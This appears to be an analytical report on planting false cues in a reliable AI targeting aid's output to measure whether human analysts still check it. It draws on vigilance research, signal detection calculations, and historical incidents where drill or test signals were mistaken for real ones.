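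The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability rises with the length of a test. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long should have reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), so doubling a test's length should raise its reliability from 0.7 to about 0.82. The formula matched the observed results for airport data well, though this was uncertain beforehand because every item appears in a different bag.

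About 100 fictional items per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, a common minimum for comparing groups, provided that the average hit rate was below 90%. When a result has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, the usual advice is at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9. Reaching 0.9 in the first half-year would have required 357 items per screener.

By the last half-year, meeting the same standard would have taken 728 items, more than any screener had seen, and even 0.7 would have taken 189. The average hit rate had risen over the four years, probably until most scores were bunched near the top and differed little. So a test can become less useful because people are passing it, and the same could easily happen with a targeting aid. In the West Point survey, the cadets rejected wrong AI advice an estimated 92% of the time, roughly, so errors that easy would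 do little to distinguish careful analysts from careless ones.

The airport's higher planting rate is also an advantage. An analyst with 200 nominations a day would see 100 planted errors in about 17 working days at that rate, but it would take 500 working days at a rate of one in a thousand.

A reliable score could still measure the wrong thing, such as a talent for spotting fake pictures. Buser and colleagues therefore compared the scores with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people recruited by the airport tried to carry real prohibited items through in their bags. Screeners whose hit rate on the fictional items was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. For a typical screener, that would mean going from the average pass rate of 79% to about 85%.

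This is probably the best evidence that catching planted items at work predicts catching real ones. The relationship is far from perfect, and an earlier study by Mitroff and others found a moderate correlation in one set of data and none in another. Screeners also caught a larger share of the fictional items than of the real ones, so someone who catches 90% of fictional items will not necessarily catch 90% of real weapons. A commander could likewise be wrong to assume that operators catch natural errors as often as planted ones.

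### When the fake looks fake

One reason for the gap may be that fictional items are often unconvincing. Buser and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Riz à Porta and others, in which screeners at an international airport judged that about a third of the projected images looked unrealistic and contained visible traces of editing. Other research has found that screeners sometimes recognise the fictional items because they look artificial.

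Familiarity with the images may do the same damage. Each of the airport's two libraries held about 1,000 images, with four views of every item, and the airport replaced at least 10% a year. Screeners' hit rates rose over the four years, but the researchers could not tell whether people had become better at finding weapons or had learned to recognise the images. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, which gives them a reason to learn the images.

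Testers can remove these clues more easily when they prepare the whole image in advance. Some airports do this for checked baggage by showing screeners a complete, previously recorded image of a bag with a weapon inside. Testers can inspect every image beforehand and discard any that look wrong, and they can include recorded bags with no weapon to count false alarms. With fictional items inserted into images of passing bags, Buser and colleagues had no usable figures for false alarms, so they could not distinguish screeners who were better at spotting the items from those who pressed the button more often.

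Testers of a military aid might find it easier to hide a planted error but harder to choose a realistic one. Changing a label from "bus" to "launcher" leaves no trace in the imagery. But an aid's natural errors have patterns. It may confuse launchers with fuel tankers in low sunlight and almost never with school buses. If testers choose errors that no real aid would make, operators can learn to spot those errors and still miss the aid's own.

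Telling people which signals were planted can also mislead them. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as projected images may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the message shows that nothing in it was planted. They recommend frequent covert tests with real objects partly for this reason. Similarly, an analyst who rejects an aid's label and gets no message that it was planted could wrongly conclude that the aid was right.

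The airport study can't show whether fictional weapons keep screeners alert, because it had no comparison group of screeners who worked without them. Projection is meant partly to maintain vigilance, since real bombs and guns are so rare. The case for using it that way still depends mostly on experiments like those with sonar.

### Test cases in a breast screening service

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, hid 100 test mammograms, half of them showing cancer, in the ordinary work of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months. They added them slowly enough that cancer remained rare in the radiologists' daily work.

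The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases, half of them showing cancer, in a separate session and missed only 12% of the cancers. The purpose was to study the effect of rarity. Rarity probably explains much of the difference, but reading outside normal clinical work may also have mattered.

The comparison supports a central claim in the case for live injection, because a concentrated test session made performance look much better than it was in everyday work. The study was not designed to test whether the planted cases improved anyone's reading. It also does not show that the everyday work had to be live, since a long simulated shift with very few cancers might have produced a similar miss rate.

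### From finding targets to overruling an aid

How much of this evidence applies to a military aid depends on the mistake in question. If the worry is that analysts no longer notice what the aid fails to flag, the sonar and airport evidence applies fairly well. To find a fake launcher that the aid leaves unflagged, an analyst would have to search the picture, much as a sonar operator or airport screener does, and such tests seem likely to encourage more searching.

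To catch a wrong label, the analyst has to open the imagery, notice that it contradicts the aid, and trust their own judgment over that of a machine that has been right thousands of times. Sonar experiments provide evidence about whether people look, but little about whether they will overrule the aid. Someone may look carefully at a blurred vehicle and still defer to the aid.

The West Point survey did test that step, but every participant received wrong advice. Without a comparison group that saw no planted errors, the survey could not show whether seeing an error makes people check the next recommendation more carefully.

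The review by Lyell and Coiera offers a little evidence that planted errors might keep people checking, since it found fewer automation-bias errors with aids of varying accuracy. But a user who catches a mistake by an unreliable aid learns that the aid makes mistakes. An analyst who catches a planted error is then told that a tester made it, and can reasonably conclude that the aid is as reliable as before.

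That analyst may still check more, but to pass the tests rather than because they have come to doubt the aid. This could be good enough for the commander, since someone who opens every image in case it is a test will also see the natural errors. It stops being good enough if the planted errors are recognisable or appear only on quiet days, because the analyst can then pass the tests without checking the rest.

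The vigilance experiments also lasted only hours, and Mackie and colleagues found that the benefit of injection grew during a watch. The worry with a reliable aid is that people may stop checking it after months of success, and no sonar experiment described here gave people months with such an aid. The airport records do cover years, but they follow screeners who had to inspect every bag themselves.

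### A trial that could answer the rest

Much of what remains uncertain could be tested away from operations. Researchers could have analysts review recorded imagery for several months with an aid that is almost always right, and randomly assign them to three groups. The first would work normally. The second would encounter planted errors, and after each one would be told it was planted and given feedback. The third would have a supervisor regularly review a sample of their ordinary decisions, with as much feedback but no planted errors. Without the third group, researchers couldn't tell whether a benefit came from the planted errors or from being watched, and the visits at Fort Bliss suggest that being watched might explain it.

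All three groups would also need the same independent test. The fairest one would replay the aid's own past mistakes at long intervals, without telling the analysts afterwards. If the analysts who met planted errors caught more of these mistakes than both of the other groups, that would show that planting itself helps. The researchers could also check whether the analysts who caught the most planted errors caught the most replayed ones. They should record how often analysts reject correct cues and how long they take to decide. Because the replayed mistakes must stay rare, the trial would need many analysts.

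A trial of planted errors should continue for some weeks after the planting stops. Reece and *Vigilance and Target Detection* both describe experiments by Colquhoun and Baddeley in which people who had practised with frequent signals later detected more than people who had practised with rare ones. However, performance declined most steeply in the groups for whom the frequency of signals had changed. At Fort Bliss, trainees who had earned money for good performance did worse than the control group once the money stopped. If planted errors work mainly as an incentive, a unit that stopped using them might check less than one that had never used them.

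The analysts in such a trial would know that nobody could die from their decisions, and they might behave differently at a live desk. Whether they would is the only part of the question that requires live injection to answer directly. It is worth testing only if planting has first worked in the trial, because there is little reason to try a method on a real target list if it fails to make people check recorded imagery.

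## How many false cues a unit would need, and how planting them changes the result

A hypothetical crew reviews 200 cues a day from an aid that gets one in 1,000 wrong, so it meets a natural error about every five days. Collecting 100 of these errors would take about 500 days, and someone would still have to work out afterwards which cues were wrong. If testers make 1% of the cues wrong, the crew sees two planted errors a day and reaches 100 in 50 days.

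This time saving is the clearest argument for planting false cues. But the crew now encounters about eleven times as many errors as before. People who encounter more errors tend to check differently, so the 50-day test may measure a habit that it created.

### How precise a catch rate is

Suppose the crew catches 80 of the 100 planted errors. If the errors are equally hard to catch and the results are independent, the standard error of a catch rate c from n errors is √(c(1 − c)/n), or 4 percentage points here. The 95% interval is about two standard errors on each side, so the true catch rate probably lies between 72% and 88%.

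With only 10 planted errors and eight caught, the margin grows to about 25 points. The formula works badly for so few errors, and here it gives a range that extends past 100%. An exact calculation gives a range of 44% to 97%. A commander with that result can't tell whether the crew misses half the errors or hardly any.

A crew that catches all 30 planted errors could still be missing nearly one error in ten. If its true miss rate is m, its chance of catching 30 in a row is (1 − m)^30, which is still 5% when m is 9.5%. To rule out miss rates above 1% by the same 5% threshold, the crew would have to catch about 300 in a row, which would take 150 days at two planted errors a day.

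Detecting a decline in a crew's checking takes still more planted errors. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 80%, the tester needs about 200 planted errors before the fall and 200 after it. At a planting rate of 1%, each set of 200 takes 100 days to collect, and most month-to-month changes in the measured catch rate would be noise.

### What an ideal checker would do

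Signal detection theory can also help estimate how planting changes a crew's checking. Here the "signal" is an error by the aid. The operator judges how wrong each cue looks, and these judgments form a bell curve around one average for correct cues and another around a higher average for wrong cues. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. An operator with a d′ of zero cannot tell wrong cues from correct ones. An operator with a d′ of 2 who challenges every cue that falls above the midpoint between the averages will catch 84% of the errors and needlessly challenge 16% of the correct cues.

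The midpoint is rarely the best place to draw the line. Gawron gives the standard formula for the best one, which also counts the benefits of right decisions. Without those benefits, it becomes:

β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a needless challenge / cost of a missed error)

Here p is error prevalence, the share of all cues that are wrong. The operator should challenge a cue when their impression is at least β times as likely to arise if the cue is wrong as if it is correct. This puts the best criterion ln(β)/d′ standard deviations above the midpoint (*Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*).

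Suppose the crew's d′ is 2 and a missed error does 100 times as much harm as a needless challenge. Without planted cues, p is 0.1% and β is about 10, so an ideal checker needs strong evidence before challenging a cue. That checker catches only 44% of the errors and challenges 1.6% of the correct cues, or about three a day. Missing more than half of the errors can therefore be the best policy rather than a sign of carelessness, when errors are very rare and every needless challenge does some harm.

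Planting false cues at a rate of 1% raises p to about 1.1% and lowers β to about 0.9. A checker with the same eyesight, facing the same consequences for mistakes, now catches 85% of errors. Needless challenges rise to 17% of correct cues, or about 34 a day.

The size of the change depends heavily on d′:

| Sensitivity (d′) | Catch rate, no planting | Catch rate, 1% planted | Needless challenges a day, no planting | Needless challenges a day, 1% planted |
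|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 73% | 0.5 | 69 |
| 2 | 44% | 85% | 3 | 34 |
| 3 | 77% | 94% | 2 | 14 |

All three values of d′ are plausible. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some planted errors. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings, which implies a d′ of about 1.1. At the high end, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, measured a d′ of about 3.0 in students who had no aid and watched a hard-to-read gauge for failures.

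These calculations rely on several simplifying assumptions. Gawron relays the psychologist Donald Broadbent's objections that the two bell curves may differ in width, that evidence may not line up on a single scale, and that people are neither perfectly informed nor always rational. The formula also uses the true error prevalence, whereas a real operator acts on a guess. The reveal affects that guess, because an operator who unknowingly approves a planted error learns nothing from it about how common errors are until the message arrives.

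The example also assumes that operators mind missing a planted error as much as a natural one. If they cared only a tenth as much about planted errors, the ideal catch rate would rise from 44% to about 58% instead of 85%. The model also describes operators who look at every cue, whereas the concern with a reliable aid is that they have stopped looking. But roughly the same reasoning applies to the decision to look, because opening an image is worth more when errors are common.

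### Whether real people shift this way

The evidence for the direction of the change is strong. In the experiment that began this line of research, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. They also found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists.

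Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average effect may be inflated. Few of the experiments tested target rates below 1%, and they compared rare targets with targets that appeared in about half of the images. In the example, planting false cues raises the crew's rate from 0.1% to 1.1%, so applying the theory to that crew means extrapolating beyond most of the data.

Live injection also requires evidence on whether planting some items changes how people treat the rest. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested this on a commercial platform where 290 people competed for prizes by identifying cancerous blood cells. A third of the images had known answers, and participants received feedback on those. They received none on the other two-thirds, 20% of which showed cancerous cells. When the researchers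 raised the share of cancerous cells among the known images from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells among the other images but raised more false alarms there.

People usually shift their criterion less than an ideal checker would. In *Base-rate sensitivity through implicit learning*, the best β was 3, but participants averaged 1.15 or 1.34, depending on their training, and moved closer to 3 with practice. *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism* reports that people with and without autism fell further short when the evidence was weak. If the crew in the example moved its criterion only half as far from the midpoint as it should, planting would raise its catch rate from 66% to 85% and its needless challenges from about 12 to 33 a day. Planting would make less difference than it would for an ideal crew, mainly because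 this crew would already catch more errors without it.

Experiments have given mixed results on whether the extra catches bring extra false alarms. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the ordinary trials, and the researchers mixed in 50 more trials that always contained a T and gave feedback. Students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, with no detectable rise in false alarms, which stayed very rare. In a later experiment in the series, which tracked eye movements, students were also more likely to look at the target at all.

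Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested catch trials using blurred discs that resembled tumours. Adding the trials raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Compared with a system in which two people read every image, catch trials probably raised the hit rate, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%. Sensitivity, the ability to tell images with a target from those without, stayed about the same. Chen and Howe advised against trying the method in a clinic. They had told participants about the catch trials in advance, so the shift towards reporting targets did not depend on hiding the test.

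The difference between the stimuli probably explains much of this disagreement. A T is unmistakable once someone looks at it, so most of the gain comes from looking. A blurred disc can fool someone who is looking straight at it, and a person who wants to miss fewer discs has to accept more false alarms. An analyst who opens an image and sees a school bus labelled as a launcher is like the person looking for a T. If the aid's usual error is to mislabel a blurred fuel tanker, planting false cues may lead analysts to challenge many more correct labels.

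None of these experiments asked people to overrule an aid. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, came closer by giving 36 people short programming tasks and an AI agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden defect. Participants found and fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and, after learning how they had done, 51% in the second. They made extra checks about equally often in both rounds, but the later checks were better targeted. One participant had begun to suspect that "there might be a trap in the questions". Some of the improvement may reflect practice.

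### Permanent and occasional testing

If planted errors make a crew check more, a commander could plant them permanently to catch more natural errors, but the crew would also make more needless challenges. In the worked example, the crew would catch about 41 more of every 100 natural errors. Those 100 errors would occur over about 500 days, and in that time the crew would make some 15,000 additional needless challenges, or about 375 for each additional natural error caught.

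The example treated a missed error as only 100 times as harmful as a needless challenge, so the permanent programme does more harm than good, even without counting any harm from the planted cues themselves. The ideal checker was already balancing the two harms as well as it could for natural errors, and planting made it guard against errors that mostly do not matter outside the test. A permanent programme makes more sense if the crew is too reluctant to object, has stopped opening the images, or has underestimated the harm of a missed error. If a missed error can destroy a school and a needless challenge takes two minutes, 375 challenges are a small burden. They may not be worthwhile if each one could let a real launcher escape.

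Occasional testing has the opposite problem. Suppose the commander plants errors for 50 days, finds a catch rate of 85%, and stops. If the crew then goes back to its old criterion, its catch rate returns to 44%, but the commander's report still shows 85%. This 41-point error is far larger than the 8-point sampling margin, and planting more cues during the test would reduce only the sampling margin.

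It is unclear how long the extra vigilance lasts. Chen and Howe cite earlier studies in which the effect of a burst of frequent targets wore off within a few dozen trials, a number this crew would get through in a morning. Dissanayake and colleagues saw something similar after the agent made an obvious mistake. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately afterwards, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This is weak evidence because the group with the gap had only six people. If vigilance does fade that fast, widely spaced planted errors would give a fairly accurate picture of ordinary checking, though a crew that knows a test period has begun may stay alert throughout.

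The reveal could make the distortion worse. Operators seldom learn whether their ordinary decisions were right, so reveals may be most of the feedback they get, and every reveal is about an error. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people got feedback only during periods with many targets and kept expecting frequent targets afterwards.

A tester can reduce the distortion by planting fewer errors. At a planting rate of 0.1%, the ideal catch rate rises only from 44% to 58%, but collecting 100 planted errors takes 500 days. Waiting for 100 natural errors would take just as long, although with planted errors the tester knows which cues were wrong. The tester could also show one planted error to each of 100 operators. If word did not spread, none of them would have adjusted to the test yet, but the result would describe the force as a whole and not any particular crew.

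The tester can also use the crew's log to check whether planting changed the crew's criterion for rejecting cues. Natural errors are so rare that nearly all of the crew's rejections before the test must have been needless. If rejections of unplanted cues jump from three a day to 34 when planting starts, the criterion has changed, and the tester should not treat the catch rate during the test as the crew's normal rate. The tester can try to correct for the change. Catching 85% of errors while challenging 17% of correct cues implies a d′ of 2, and a crew with that d′ that used to challenge 1.6% of correct cues would have caught about 44% of errors. This correction works only if the crew's sensitivity stayed the same. If the crew had not been opening the images before the test, its real catch rate was lower than the corrected figure, and the correction would hide the lapse that the commander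 was looking for.

### Planted errors that are easier than natural ones

A catch rate also depends on which errors the tester chooses, so a tester could make the same crew look careful or careless without meaning to. Dissanayake and colleagues planted a defect in each of several programming tasks, and participants' success ranged from 8% on one defect to 75% on another. This difference had not shown up in the pilot. In *EduPanel*, experts caught 29% of planted errors when the AI's rating was wrong by two points, 41% when it was off by three and 55% when it was off by four.

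The mix of planted errors matters as much as their difficulty. For example, 90% of the aid's natural errors might be fuel tankers labelled as launchers, which the crew catches 40% of the time, and the other 10% might be buses, which it catches 95% of the time. A test with equal numbers of tankers and buses would give a catch rate of about 68%, but weighting the two rates by how often each error naturally occurs would give about 46%.

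Weighting requires a record of the aid's natural errors, but such records tend to leave out errors nobody noticed. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which used 100 planted errors to test AI reviewers of scientific papers, warns that the planted errors may not resemble those in real papers and suggests a correction. If reviewers catch only 10% of a certain type of error, there are probably about ten times as many as they have found. The same correction could be applied to an aid's errors, except for types that nobody has ever caught.

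An unrepresentative mix can also skew what the crew learns. In another experiment by Becker and colleagues, students looked for either a T or an O. When all of the additional trials contained the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. They did improve on a letter that appeared in only 20% of the additional trials, so a tester may not need to plant every type equally often. But if all the planted cues are buses, a crew's catch rate might steadily improve even though it catches no more tankers than before.

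### Results for a crew and for each of its members

If five analysts share the 200 cues, each sees two planted errors in five days and only 20 in the 50-day test. If an analyst catches 16 of those 20, the margin of error on the catch rate is about 18 percentage points either way. Showing each analyst 100 planted errors would take 250 days. Each analyst would see about 73 in half a year. The airport screeners whom Buser and colleagues studied saw an average of 345 fictional items in the same length of time, and even their scores were often too unreliable to justify consequences for an individual.

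A pooled result for the whole crew is more precise than individual results, but it can hide an analyst who misses most errors. Four analysts who each catch 95% of errors and one who catches 20% average 80%, the same as five analysts who each catch 80%. If each analyst sees twenty planted errors, that is enough to notice the one who catches only four, but far too few to rank the other four analysts. A unit could reasonably use individual results to look for gross lapses and start a conversation, and treat only the pooled result as a measurement.

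The crew's catch rate also depends on how it combines its members' judgments. If three ideal checkers review every cue independently and the majority decides, they catch only 41% of errors without planting, slightly fewer than one checker alone. With 1% planting, they catch 94%. A majority does worse than a single checker whenever each member is more likely to be wrong than right. Epping and colleagues found this in earlier laboratory data. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51% of the cancerous cells, and majorities of seven missed even more. Letting any one objection stop the cue would catch more errors, but it would also multiply the needless challenges.

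Analysts who work in the same room will also warn each other. If one of them catches a planted error and says so, the other four may catch it because of the warning rather than their own checks. Suppose the 100 results come from giving the same 20 planted errors to all five analysts, and results for the same error have a correlation of 0.5. The results then provide only as much information as about 33 independent ones, and the margin of error around 80% grows from 8 points to about 14. The tester can limit this by giving each analyst different errors at different times.

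Telling the crew to keep quiet during tests would be a mistake, because it would teach them to keep quiet about real errors too. When an error is real, a commander should want the analyst who spots the bad label to alert the room.

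## What has happened when test or drill signals were taken as real

When an analyst approves a planted error, someone must withdraw the approval before anyone acts on it. Simulated attacks or drill messages have appeared several times on equipment that armed forces and emergency agencies were using in live operations. People responded as if the signals were real, and on one of these occasions five sailors died.

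Some of these incidents came from software or hardware faults, and others were exercises that the organisers thought everyone involved knew about. None began as a test of whether operators rely too much on an automated aid, but they are relevant because planting false cues in live operations would deliberately create much the same situation.

### Missiles from the USS Saratoga

On the night of 1 October 1992, the American aircraft carrier USS *Saratoga* was in the Mediterranean for a NATO exercise in which some allied ships would play the enemy from midnight. At about 8:30 p.m., an officer in the ship's combat direction center set up a short-notice simulated missile attack on three of those ships without making sure that everyone taking part knew about it. The Naval Safety Command's account of what happened next is based on the findings of the Navy's court of inquiry.

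Just after 11:30 p.m., a supervisor woke two missile technicians who slept beside their launcher controls. Something the supervisor said made one of them think at first that it was an exercise, but they had never had an unplanned missile drill in the middle of the night. A lieutenant then phoned and told them to track surface ships, and the urgent tone made them think the threat was real.

In the combat direction center, another operator sat down at the console that passed targets to the launcher. Nobody told this operator about the exercise either. The tactical action officer, who was directing the watch, said to "take" the three ships, a term for real engagements. At 11:53 the console operator asked for permission to "arm and tune" the missiles, and the officer agreed. The operators had learned that this phrase meant preparing to fire for real, but neither the tactical action officer nor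 the weapons coordinator who relayed the request knew that.

When the order reached the launcher, one of the technicians asked, "Is this the real thing?" The console operator said yes without checking with the officers in the same room. One of the technicians then went to the launcher and set its safety switches and plugs for firing. The technician could hear jets on the deck getting ready to take off.

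The tactical action officer gave an order that the operators understood as permission to fire, and two missiles left the ship at 12:04 a.m. The console operator reported the launch and got the startled reply that it was all an exercise. Seventeen seconds after launch, the missiles hit the bridge of the Turkish ship *Muavenet*. They killed five people, including the captain, and seriously injured 13.

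None of the safeguards worked. The technician's question came closest, but the only person the technicians could ask was as misinformed as they were. Their equipment did not let them speak to anyone else in the combat direction center, and they could not identify the ships on their own. A technician who believed the order was real turned off the safety switches by hand.

The court of inquiry found that key officers lacked training, that the crew had no standard terms for real and simulated firing, and that the ship had no checklist for a drill without firing. It did not blame the technicians. The crew was not obviously bad, since an inspector had ranked the *Saratoga*'s combat direction center first among the carriers the inspector had visited.

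The court made ten recommendations, including that crews repeat orders back, that the Navy standardise its terms and checklists, and that new control equipment let officers countermand a launch. None of the ten, at least in the Navy's abbreviated list, would stop crews from practising attacks with real launchers.

The *Saratoga*'s officers never meant to deceive the operators, so nobody was standing by to correct them. A planned test would have someone in that role. But an operator who believes a planted cue will still sincerely tell a colleague who asks that it is real. If the colleague has no access to the evidence, as the launcher technicians did not, the colleague will make the same mistake.

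### Simulated attacks on missile-warning equipment

The United States has at least twice mistaken a simulation for a missile attack on its own territory. The first time was on 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. Operators of a radar at Moorestown, New Jersey, were watching for launches from Cuba, and they warned NORAD that a missile would hit Tampa, Florida, at 9:02 a.m.

The warning came from a test tape. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Attack on Tampa* says that a satellite appeared on the instruments while the tape was playing, and that the mistake was soon discovered. *Falling Leaves (radar network)* also attributes the warning to the tape but says the satellite appeared later the same day. Both are brief secondary accounts. The safeguard that failed was the separation between the tape and the radar's live reports, but it is less clear what exposed the error. If the satellite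 did appear while the tape was playing, a real object may have made the simulated one more convincing.

Seventeen years later, simulated data caused a much larger alert. On 9 November 1979, NORAD was testing software on its missile-warning computers with a simulated Soviet attack. The simulated attack somehow appeared on live displays at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, although the president was not on board.

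The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, relays an account by Robert Gates, a former White House official who later ran the CIA. According to Gates, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was told by phone that 250 missiles were on their way, and then in a second call that there were 2,200. A minute before he meant to call President Carter, he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. The story is second-hand, but NORAD's own staff later told a senator that almost from the start they had seen "a very high probability" that the attack was false.

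The test data flowed for three minutes, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation, and NORAD took eight minutes from its first appearance to assess that no attack was under way. The separation between test and live software had failed, but NORAD was able to catch the error by comparing the data with other sensors.

Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but was turned down for lack of funds. After the alert, the military spent $16 million on a test facility away from the live system. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, concluded that this kind of false alert should not recur because NORAD no longer tested on the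 live computers.

Live injection would deliberately put simulated data back on live displays. Unlike the NORAD testers, who did not intend anyone on watch to see their data, a tester who plants a cue expects the operator to see it and can withdraw it quickly. But the tester would also need to know every other screen where the cue had appeared.

### The false alerts of June 1980

NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending messages in the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the numbers of missiles. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes the investigation for the Senate.

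At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Staff phoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. The duty controller nevertheless sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start their engines.

The controller had been told to alert the bombers and their refuelling tankers at any indication of an attack. Missiles from a submarine might arrive within minutes and would destroy any bombers still on the ground. Starting the engines was also easy to undo, while sending the bombers on a nuclear mission would have needed many further decisions by senior leaders. The crews soon got orders to shut the engines down but stay in the aircraft.

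More false missiles then appeared on displays, first at Strategic Air Command and later at the Pentagon. But the satellites and the radar used to detect submarine launches sent their data directly to all the main command posts, as well as through NORAD. Each post could compare two displays, and only the one fed by NORAD showed missiles. The numbers of missiles also differed from post to post and did not follow the pattern of a real attack. Within minutes, everyone concluded that the data were wrong.

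The direct sensor data was the safeguard that worked. The message format failed because it let a single faulty chip turn a line check into an attack warning. Nothing checked the outgoing messages, and NORAD could not see what it was sending to the other posts.

Calling off the alert led to another response. The Pentagon's duty officer convened a high-level conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Under the normal procedure for such a conference, the Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared to take off. It took off even though NORAD's commander had by then confirmed that there was no attack, and it stayed in the air for several hours, according to the National Security Archive. A message meant to end a false alarm can therefore cause further action if people associate its channel with emergencies.

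NORAD then tried to reproduce the fault by running the system in the same configuration. It succeeded on the afternoon of 6 June, and the bomber crews started their engines again. This second alert resembles live injection more closely than the first did, because NORAD was deliberately trying to recreate an error on equipment still connected to people who would act on it.

NORAD afterwards changed the line checks to report only the state of the line, without missile counts. It added software to check outgoing messages, a display of what it was sending, and an alarm for any message that reported missiles. Strategic Air Command required its duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

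Hart and Goldwater wrote that "the total system worked properly" because people had recognised the machine's error. But they also asked whether the same people could have dealt with a real attack if it had followed a burst of false data.

Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, thought officials were too confident. If the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time, or if relations had been tenser, commanders might have launched the bombers. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* similarly argues that unrelated launches or a loss of communications would have made such an alarm much more serious.

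The command posts also knew from experience that a warning could be wrong, because they had handled far more false alarms than an analyst with a reliable aid would. From January 1979 to the end of June 1980, they held 147 conferences to evaluate detections of possible threats to North America, or about eight a month.

### Simulated tracks on 11 September 2001

On the morning of the 11 September attacks, NORAD was running an exercise called Vigilant Guardian. At 8:38 a.m., air traffic controllers in Boston phoned the military sector defending the airspace over the northeastern United States to report that hijackers had taken over American Airlines Flight 11 and to ask for fighters. The 9/11 Commission's *We Have Some Planes* records that the sector replied, "Is this real-world or exercise?" The caller said it was not an exercise or a test, and the sector ordered two fighters to battle stations.

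This question was much the same as the one asked on the *Saratoga*, but this time the person answering knew the answer, and the exchange delayed the sector by a few seconds.

The exercise's simulated radar feed was still set to come on, and it apparently did at about 9:30. Miles Kara, a 9/11 Commission staff member, used audio recordings to reconstruct what happened in *9-11*, on the blog oredigger61. The trackers were searching for Flight 11 because a mistaken report had placed it on the way to Washington, when it had already hit the World Trade Center. Someone, probably the mission crew commander, Major Nasypany, told them to "turn the sim switches off". They had the order within ten seconds. NORAD's instruction to stop all exercise inputs came about 40 minutes later.

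Nobody had disconnected the simulation in the 50 minutes or so since the first call, so that safeguard failed. The crew's knowledge of the exercise still protected them, because they recognised the simulated tracks and had a switch to remove them. Under live injection, the crew would not know there was anything to switch off, and would depend on a tester who was watching and could be reached.

The 9/11 Commission concluded that the exercise did not delay the military response, and judged that the response was "if anything, expedited" because extra staff were on duty. General Richard Myers, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, estimated at a 9/11 Commission (2004) hearing that the response would have been very similar without the exercise.

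That is good evidence that an announced exercise can give way quickly to a real emergency, but much weaker evidence about unannounced false cues. Other false information affected the response that morning. The sector launched fighters from Langley Air Force Base in Virginia to meet the non-existent Flight 11, and later sent others to intercept a Delta flight that had not been hijacked. A convincing planted track might have diverted aircraft in the same way until someone withdrew it.

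### The Hawaii missile alert

On 13 January 2018, a drill led Hawaii's emergency agency to warn the whole state of a missile attack. According to an investigation by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the alert system, the night-shift supervisor began the unannounced missile drill at 8:05 a.m. by phoning the officers who were starting the day shift (MPR News, 2018).

According to the FCC's testimony to the Senate, *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (McGinnis, 2018), a supervisor played a recording that included the words "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also "this is not a drill". One officer reported hearing only the second phrase and believing that an attack was really happening. At 8:07 that officer sent a live alert to phones and broadcasters across Hawaii. The other officers understood that it was an exercise.

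The day supervisor, who could have intervened, thought the drill was for the night shift and was not in the room. The agency's procedures also let one officer send a missile alert without anyone else's approval, so nothing stopped the alert from reaching the public.

The agency realised its mistake quickly but had no procedure for correcting it. It announced on social media at 8:20 that the alarm was false. It took 38 minutes to issue a correction through the alert system itself, according to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*.

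The FCC called the officer's failure to hear or understand that it was a test the "primary human error", according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*. That seems a little harsh, because the recording contradicted itself. The account of the officer's state of mind also comes from a written statement, which the FCC could not fully evaluate because the officer refused to speak to it, according to NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert*.

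The FCC recommended a second person's approval for major alerts, software that clearly separates tests from live messages, and regular practice in a closed test environment. It also wanted agencies to send any correction over the same systems as a false alert. In its final report, it advised them not to use the phrase "this is not a drill" in drills, according to the Associated Press' *Botched Hawaii Missile Alert Prompts Advice on Alert Drills* (2018).

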